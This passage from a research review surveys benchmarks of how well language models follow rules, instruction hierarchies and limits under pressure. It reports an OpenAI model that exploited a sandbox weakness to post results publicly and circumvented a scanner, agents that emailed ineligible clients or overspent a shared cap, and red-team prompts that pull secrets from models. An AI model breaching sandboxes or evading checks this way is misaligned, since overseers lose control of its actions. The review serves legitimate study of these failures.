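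Sun and colleagues also replaced the conclusions of rules with false ones and counted an answer as correct if it followed the false rule. On common-sense questions with a single rule, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 97.2% with true rules to 33.6% with false ones, so some of its correct answers with true rules probably came from what it already knew. However, GPT-4o followed only 8.2% of the false rules about harmful content when it saw one rule at a time, but 68.4% when each came with two irrelevant ones. Irrelevant rules shouldn't make a rule easier to carry out, so the lower figure probably reflects something else about the test.

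Triggering errors were common when a rule had long conditions, as in rules about family relationships and criminal cases, while execution errors were common when the conditions were simple but the conclusion was false. The researchers made this comparison only with false rules, so execution errors may be less common with rules that agree with common sense.

Training on one kind of rule helped only slightly with others. After training on invented rules about strings of letters, Llama 2 7B improved from 40.4% to 42.9% on family relationships. Training on family relationships raised its score to 89.5%.

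### Real rulebooks

*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tests models on rules that people have to follow in real life. It uses 10 rules from American Airlines' baggage policy, 31 from US tax forms and 54 from the agreements that govern player contracts and trades in NBA basketball. The benchmark has 816 problems at three levels of difficulty, and each prompt includes the relevant rulebook.

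For baggage and tax, the researchers turned the rules into scripts that calculate the right answer. Basketball transactions were too varied for this, so trained annotators wrote the cases, decided whether each transaction was legal and listed the rules it involved. GPT-4o extracted the steps from each response so that the researchers could check both the model's final answer and the rules it had used.

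| Problems | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a worked example | o1-preview | o1-preview with a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage, easiest | 2% | 32% | 54% | 63% |
| Baggage, hardest | 0% | 5% | 21% | 46% |
| Tax, easiest | 42% | 57% | 72% | 68% |
| Tax, hardest | 0% | 0% | 19% | 24% |

A model can apply most individual rules correctly and still get every final answer wrong. On the hardest tax problems, GPT-4o used 90.8% of the necessary rules and correctly applied 94.5% of the rules it used, but any single error makes the final amount wrong.

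Models most often overlooked rules that apply only under certain conditions, such as those for oversized bags. American Airlines charges only the higher of the fees for excess weight and excess size. In one case the fees were $200 and $30, and the model charged $230 instead of $200. With the NBA rules, models often confused similar provisions. One model let a team with room under the salary cap use an exception meant for teams in a different financial position, which allowed a first-year salary of about $12.8 million instead of $8.0 million. Some errors were plain arithmetic, such as a tax calculation off by $20.

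Adding tax forms filled with zeros, which should not affect the answer, lowered accuracy considerably. Adding meaningless text of the same length made little difference, so the extra rules must have caused the drop.

RuleBench and RuleArena tested models from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models became common. The advantage of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, suggests that current models would do better, but we can't determine from these scores by how much. More recent evidence comes from tests in which the model has to act on the rules.

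### Serving a customer under a written policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI agent a company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. GPT-4 plays a customer with a hidden goal. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. At the end, a program compares the database with the only outcome that fits both the policy and the customer's wishes, and checks whether the agent gave the customer any required information.

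GPT-4o was the best of the twelve models, completing 61.2% of the online shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. When it attempted each shop task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than 25% of them. That share would have been only about 2% if every task had been equally hard, so the model must have been reliable on some tasks and poor at others.

The researchers also removed the policy from the prompt, which tests whether the agent's success depends on the rules:

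| Model | Shop, with policy | Shop, without | Airline, with policy | Airline, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

The shop's rules are close to common sense, and GPT-4o complied with most of them without seeing them. The airline's rules on baggage and cancellation are more arbitrary, and about two thirds of GPT-4o's successes on the airline tasks depended on having the policy. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely used the airline's policy.

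A failed task doesn't always mean a broken rule. Of 36 failures by GPT-4o in the shop, a quarter were wrong decisions about what the policy required or allowed. In just over half, the agent gave wrong information or entered wrong details, such as choosing the wrong lamp for an exchange. In the rest, it completed only part of the request. The test also misses some violations. An agent can return an item without first asking for the confirmation the policy requires and still pass, because the database ends up in the correct state.

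### From flight changes to banking

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company scenario in which the customer has to perform some of the steps because the agent can't do them all. Success rates dropped significantly when agents had to guide a customer instead of doing everything alone.

Scores on this family of benchmarks have risen a lot since 2024. Codesota's *tau2 bench*, a page that collects published results, lists 89.7% for GLM-5 in 2026 as the highest score but marks it as unverified. Better models may not explain all of the rise. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a recent release of τ²-bench includes more than 75 fixes to the shop and airline tasks, so some earlier failures may have been caused by errors in the benchmark. Researchers at Princeton also removed some results from their *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the examples given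 to the agent included test tasks.

The latest extension, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is much harder. The agent has to search about 700 linked documents to find out what the rules are. *Learning on the Job* (2026) puts the best published success rate at around 25%. The rate rises only to about 40% when the prompt already contains the documents needed for the task, so finding the rules is only part of the difficulty. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, later reported in an update that about 63 percentage points of possible improvement remained, which implies a best score of around 37%.

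### Using tools without breaking a constraint

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks that require an agent to answer questions with tools while obeying an average of seven types of constraint. Some are conditional, such as getting authorization before opening certain data or making a log entry whenever it updates a record. Others limit the number of tool calls or set the format of the final answer. A program checks every step for violations, not just the outcome. When it finds one, it sends the agent an explanation and a prompt to try again.

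The strict score requires the agent to answer every question without any violations. The lenient score also allows violations that the agent later corrects.

| Model, with reasoning on | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 19.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.2% | 11.8% |

None of the nine models exceeded 20% on the strict score. The highest lenient score was 34.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning off. GPT-5.2 broke fewer constraints than Opus, but Opus corrected a larger share of its violations (65.4%). By comparison, o3 corrected only 18.6%.

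These rates depend on correctness as well as compliance, because an agent that obeys every constraint but gets an answer wrong also fails. Still, every model broke at least one constraint in more than half the tasks. Models most often had trouble with limits on tool calls and required content in the final answer, neither of which involves a complicated condition. CCTU is therefore better evidence about whether models can obey many constraints while using tools than about whether they can handle exceptions.

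### Turning rules into code

A company can write some rules as a program instead of relying on the model to apply them. The program can calculate a baggage fee, or check each of the model's actions and block those that break a rule. It does the arithmetic correctly and treats identical cases the same way, however long the conversation has been.

RuleArena offers some evidence that letting a program do the calculation helps. When GPT-4o wrote Python code for the baggage problems instead of working out the fee in text, its accuracy rose from 32% to 44% on the easiest problems and from 16% to 33% on the middle level. Most answers were still wrong, because code that omits a rule produces the wrong fee even when its arithmetic is correct.

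Code written in advance by a programmer can contain the same kind of mistake. Suppose the programmer for the invented airline reads the gold exemption as making one bag entirely free. The program will then charge nothing to every gold member with a single 26 kg bag, when each should pay the €100 surcharge. A model might make that mistake only occasionally, but people can inspect the program, test it on known cases and correct it once for everyone. For CCTU, a language model wrote the checking code, and students reviewed each piece until two students in a row found nothing wrong. Such review is especially worthwhile for code that blocks actions, because a faulty check can stop an action that the policy allows, just as faulty verifiers reject correct answers.

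Even correct code depends on the information it receives. In τ-bench, the program that handles payments rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, because it can check the profile. But the agent enters the number of bags the customer must pay for, and the booking program does not check that number against the baggage policy. Similarly, a program could require a "customer has confirmed" field before a refund, but if the agent fills in that field, the program can't verify that the customer agreed.

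An agent whose action is blocked also still has to work out what to do instead. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tasks in τ²-bench into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must make a change. A program that blocked every change would prevent all the forbidden ones, but the agent would fail every task that requires a change.

Checks on single actions can also miss mistakes that involve several steps. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to exchange two items, and the policy allows only one exchange request per order, so the agent has to put both items in the same request. GPT-4o exchanged one item first, which made it impossible to exchange the other. The policy allowed that first request, so a program that checked only the request would not have blocked it. To prevent the mistake, the program would have needed information found only in the conversation, where the customer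 asked to exchange a second item.

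## Do models keep to their rules when something pulls the other way?

A model that writes 17 words when asked for 15 has not managed to follow the rule, since nothing in the request favours a longer sentence. A model fails differently when it sets aside a rule it can follow for the sake of something else. For example, a model may reveal a secret password when a user asks for it, or an agent may exceed its budget to reach a target.

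A single output often can't show whether a model broke a rule because of an opposing request or goal, or would have broken it anyway. A researcher can tell these apart by measuring how often the model follows the rule without the opposing request or goal, then adding it and measuring again. If compliance was already poor, it can't be attributed to the opposition.

### Simple rules and uncooperative users

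Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, made an early comparison of this kind with RuLES, a benchmark of 14 role-play scenarios and 19 rules. Nine rules forbid something, such as revealing a secret key, and ten require a particular response. Short programs check the replies by searching for text, but they miss some violations. For example, a model that reveals the password "Open Sesame" in lowercase still passes.

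The test cases come in three suites: Benign, where the user talks about something unrelated; Basic, where the user directly asks the model to break the rule; and Redteam, where the user tries to trick it. The strongest version of GPT-4 had a nearly perfect score but still failed 93 of the roughly 1,700 test cases, including 18 in the Basic suite.

Two small models from the same study illustrate both kinds of failure. The table gives the share of test cases passed.

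| Model | Kind of rule | Benign | Basic | Redteam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Ban | 99.1% | 82.2% | 49.6% |
| | Required response | 13.6% | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Ban | 100% | 43.1% | 46.2% |
| | Required response | 58.4% | 23.2% | 23.1% |

Mistral followed every ban until the user asked it to break them, and then it broke more than half. Following the bans without such a request is easy, because a reply about something else is unlikely to contain the secret. Llama rarely gave the required responses even when the user didn't oppose them, so most of those failures weren't caused by a conflict with the user's wishes.

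Developers can put their rules in a system message, which is separate from the user's messages and which many models are supposed to give more weight. In RuLES, moving the rules there barely changed the scores. GPT models gained up to 0.5 points out of 10, while Claude and Llama 2 Chat models lost up to 0.3.

The official chat versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma scored significantly lower than the same models before alignment tuning, the training that makes a model behave responsibly. Learning to avoid harmful answers evidently doesn't teach a model to obey a developer's arbitrary rules. Training on the rules themselves helped. After training on 475 examples resembling the Basic suite, Llama 2 7B Chat's score rose from 4.3 to 8.3 points, and it obeyed 95.5% of the bans in the Redteam suite. Mu and colleagues call this an idealized experiment because the training examples were so similar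 to the test.

### Whose instruction counts?

If a developer and a user give contradictory instructions, the model needs to know whose to follow. OpenAI's order is system, developer, user, tool, where "system" means the model's provider and "tool" means text that a tool returns, such as a web page. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let C<sub>i</sub> be the set of responses that the i-th source in this order would accept, and B<sub>0</sub> the set of all responses. Then

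B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ C<sub>i</sub> if some response lies in both sets, and B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> otherwise.

In other words, the model obeys a lower-ranking source only where this doesn't mean disobeying a higher one. Suppose the developer requires English and the user asks for French in under 50 words. Read literally, the formula discards both of the user's instructions, because no English text can satisfy both. Applying the step to each instruction separately is more sensible and keeps the word limit. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) sets the same standard, that a model should reject only the conflicting parts of a request and still help with the rest.

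Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether models obey the system message over the user when the two conflict, using pairs of rules that a program can check. In one pair, the system message requires at least 10 sentences and the user asks for fewer than 5. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs and swapped the two rules in half the prompts, for a total of 1,200 prompts. Given a single rule, the six models complied 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the rules conflicted, they obeyed the system message on average between 9.6% (Qwen2.5 7B) and 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the time.

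Because of the swapping, a model that ignored where each rule came from and always satisfied the same rule in each pair would obey the system message half the time. All six models averaged less than that. They also had strong preferences when neither rule had priority. Every model favoured lower case over capitals and more than 10 sentences over fewer than 5.

However, the models could apply a ranking if the prompt spelled it out. Geng and colleagues labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model which to prefer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then obeyed the higher-ranking rule in 77.7% of responses, up from 20.3%, even though it was the user's message that explained the ranking. Much of the original failure therefore came from the model not treating the system message as having more authority, rather than from an inability to choose between rules.

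*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes more carefully. It has 3,538 examples from nine tasks, including formatting, translation and guarding a password. Each task has three versions. The first puts all the instructions in one message, the second spreads compatible instructions over several sources, and the third has a lower-ranking source contradict a higher one.

| Model | One message | Several sources, compatible | Several sources, conflicting |
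|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

All four models can do the tasks. Llama loses 13.5 points when the instructions come from several sources without conflicting, and a further 65 when they conflict. A lost point doesn't always mean that the model followed the wrong source, since the scoring also penalizes answers that carry out both instructions or ask which one to follow.

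Conflict did much less harm in *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 500 realistic system messages and five user turns for each. GPT-4o satisfied all the relevant constraints in 77.8% of turns when the user's request was compatible with the system message, and in 71.4% when it was not. The two rates were nearly equal for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 did better on conflicting turns (47.7%) than on compatible ones (41.9%), which suggests that conflict does not always make the task harder. Conflict probably did less harm here because a model can often pass a conflicting turn in SysBench by declining the request, while Geng and colleagues' pairs require a text of a certain form.

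### Newer models and training on conflicts

Models from 2026 do far better on direct conflicts, but results vary between models. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on scenarios in which a user asks for something the system message forbids. The average compliance rate was 84.6%, compared with 96.6% on requests without a conflict. GPT-5.4 reached 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, while Qwen3 235B, an open model from 2025, reached 60.4%. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, so they have some interest in finding weaknesses.

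| What the system message restricts | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Topics and opinions | 93.8% |
| The details of a tool call, such as its target | 91.5% |
| Format and wording | 84.5% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 84.5% |
| Disclosure of information | 82.0% |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% |

Models followed a ban on one tool 89.5% of the time but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. The total ban is simpler to understand and remember, so models probably break it more often because following it may prevent them from doing what the user wants. When only one tool is banned, they may still find another way to do it.

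Clearer wording also improved compliance. Across 99 scenarios, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system message added an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. Some of the failures under the plain wording may therefore have occurred because it was unclear whether the user could make an exception.

The average was lower, at 69.6%, when the conflicting instruction was in text returned by a tool. Scores ranged from 5.4% for Qwen3 235B to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. A good score on the test with user instructions didn't guarantee a good one here. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on the user test but 61.2% on the tool test.

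Developers can train a model directly to follow the higher-ranking instruction. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between a simple rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or not revealing a PIN, and a lower-ranking message that opposed it. A second model wrote the message and revised it based on GPT-5-Mini's responses, and a program graded the final answer. The researchers deliberately kept the rules easy so that a low reward would reflect a wrong choice between instructions rather than a lack of skill. They also added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusals of them as failures, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

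| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of the ranking | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Wins against OpenAI's older o1 in ordinary chat | 71% | 66% |

The improvement extended to tests that did not resemble the training tasks, but performance in ordinary conversation declined, including a drop in a user preference score from 0.46 to 0.40. The unchanged third row suggests that the model did not learn the whole order equally well. Real systems may need even longer orders, with several people and programs that have different levels of authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn to handle fewer than five levels and that it is unclear whether they can generalize to more.

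### Agents that go past explicit limits

For an agent, the pull against a rule often comes from the task itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, it was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat service. Participants in the public benchmark it was working on are instructed to submit results on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the model followed those instructions instead. When its sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent outside access, blocked the submission, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results publicly.

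Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission when the sandbox stopped them. They apparently stayed within the limit because they could not get past it. A model can therefore look obedient in compliance scores because it lacks the skill to disobey, and a more capable model with the same priorities then looks less obedient.

In a second case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. The model worked around the scanner and said so in its reasoning and in comments to the user. OpenAI paused internal access, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. The company reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. OpenAI chose which incidents to describe and did not say how many runs went well, so its account shows that such breaches happen but not how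 often.

OpenAI later said that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. But the same month, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its scope in internal tests.

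### Experiments with a target and a limit

Controlled experiments can vary the pressure and the rule separately. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong investment firm whose agent had to email a quarterly update. Only clients who had a certain legal status and had consented to marketing were eligible to receive it, and in one version of the database that was 14 of 415 people. A simulated manager then sent six increasingly impatient messages about the low number of recipients. None of the messages lifted a restriction or named an ineligible group.

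When the agent's instructions stated the three conditions, it contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. (The abstract gives 2 of 15, which seems to come from a version with three messages.) When the instructions said only that it helped with client communications, it contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, and in one run it emailed 220 people. Only the first 4 runs broke a stated rule, because the agent had received no rule in the other 13. In ten runs without any pressure, the agent never widened its audience.

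In all 15 runs with stated conditions, the agent searched the database for people outside the permitted group, then usually decided not to email them. Checking only the sent emails would miss these searches.

Voroshilov also concludes that the agent drops whichever condition is easiest to drop, regardless of its legal weight. The results don't quite support this. In one database, ignoring the client's legal status would have raised the pool to 94 people and ignoring consent would have raised it to 140, but the agent kept the consent rule. It dropped consent only in another database, where ignoring legal status would have left just 19 people. That pattern would also fit an agent that gives up the more serious rule last. The main study used a single model, so other models may behave differently.

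*EAIR* (2026) reports an experiment in which several agents handled five customer contacts over a simulated quarter. Each agent could approve payments of up to $20 alone, but together they had a cap of $40. In 60 episodes with ten different models, the agents exceeded the cap 48 times. In 47 of those cases, several agents had made payments that were each permissible on their own.

Breaches of this combined kind occurred in 21 of 30 episodes under mild pressure to meet performance targets and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure. With so few episodes, the difference could be chance, and the strong-pressure condition introduced new wording, consequences on a dashboard and warnings from a manager all at once. The high rate under mild pressure is more informative, because it suggests that much of the problem was difficulty keeping track of a shared total, as with a word count, rather than willingness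 to overspend. One could test this by showing every agent the remaining budget before each payment, much as NRETM shows the network how many words are left.

### Why do models break explicit limits?

Four explanations for why a model breaks a rule come up repeatedly: the rule was ambiguous, the model lost track of it in a long context, training had rewarded the model for finishing the task, or the model knowingly overrode the rule. Each explanation implies that a different change would affect compliance.

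| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | State the limit exactly and change nothing else | Breaches become rare |
| Rule lost in a long context | Repeat the rule just before the critical step | Breaches become rare although the goal is unchanged |
| Reward for finishing | Train two copies of a model, one with a reward that a breach cancels | The other copy breaks the limit more often |
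| Deliberate override | Ask for the rule just before the critical step | The model states it correctly and breaks it anyway |

Ambiguity is the explanation with the clearest experimental support. When Voroshilov changed only how the limits were stated, the number of runs with ineligible recipients fell from 13 to 4. Ambiguity can't explain the remaining 4.

The evidence on long contexts is more mixed. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that longer tasks and unreliable tools both made agents satisfy fewer constraints. Compliance fell more for the user's explicit requirements than for common-sense ones, which don't depend on the prompt, as one would expect if the agents were forgetting their instructions. But a longer task also gives an agent more chances to break a rule. The same problem affects scores for whole conversations. In SysBench, GPT-4o satisfied every constraint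 for an average of 2.7 turns out of 5 before its first failure. A model that failed at random at GPT-4o's overall rate would last only 2.4 turns, so this score isn't evidence of forgetting.

OpenAI reports that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to retain instructions better produced a model that kept to its limits for longer. The company gives no figures.

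Repeating the rule is also an imperfect test of whether the model has forgotten it, because a repetition both refreshes the model's memory and signals that the rule is important. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) argues that a model can internally give a user's request too much weight compared with the system's rule. A reminder might shift that balance even if the model remembers the rule. Asking the model to state the rule before reminding it would show whether it had forgotten.

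Reward for finishing would explain how a tendency arose in training, rather than what happens during a run. Training that rewards only results could produce a model that neglects its limits or one that knowingly overrides them. This is plausible because models trained on verifier rewards learn to pass the check without doing the task. Guo and colleagues also show that changing the reward changes which conflicting instruction a model follows. However, fixing a fault with a new reward doesn't prove that the old one caused it, and none of these studies compares two otherwise identical agents with different rewards.

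*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) offers a way to distinguish the effect of a goal from the effect of an order. Each scenario has two versions with the same files, tools and constraints. One orders the agent to deliver a result, and the other only mentions that the result would be rewarded. An agent that breaks a constraint only when ordered to deliver the result is resolving a conflict between instructions badly. If it breaks the constraint in both versions, the goal is enough to cause the violation without an order.

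The scanner incident is the strongest evidence of deliberate override, because the model wrote down what it was circumventing. This rules out forgetting and misunderstanding, at least for the scanner. If the model hadn't mentioned the circumvention, we could conclude less, since written reasoning may leave out part of what affects a model's choice.

The GitHub incident is harder to classify. "Only to Slack" is clear, but the benchmark's own instructions contradicted it, and the model may have given them priority or lost track of the Slack rule during its long work. The hour it spent on the sandbox shows that it persisted against a barrier, but doesn't show that it still remembered the rule. OpenAI replayed some of its recorded incidents to test the new monitor, and the same technique could test these explanations. Researchers could run the model many times from the moment before the submission,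 with the Slack rule repeated, with the benchmark's instruction removed, and with nothing changed. The unchanged runs are essential for comparison because OpenAI notes that a replay doesn't always lead to the same action.
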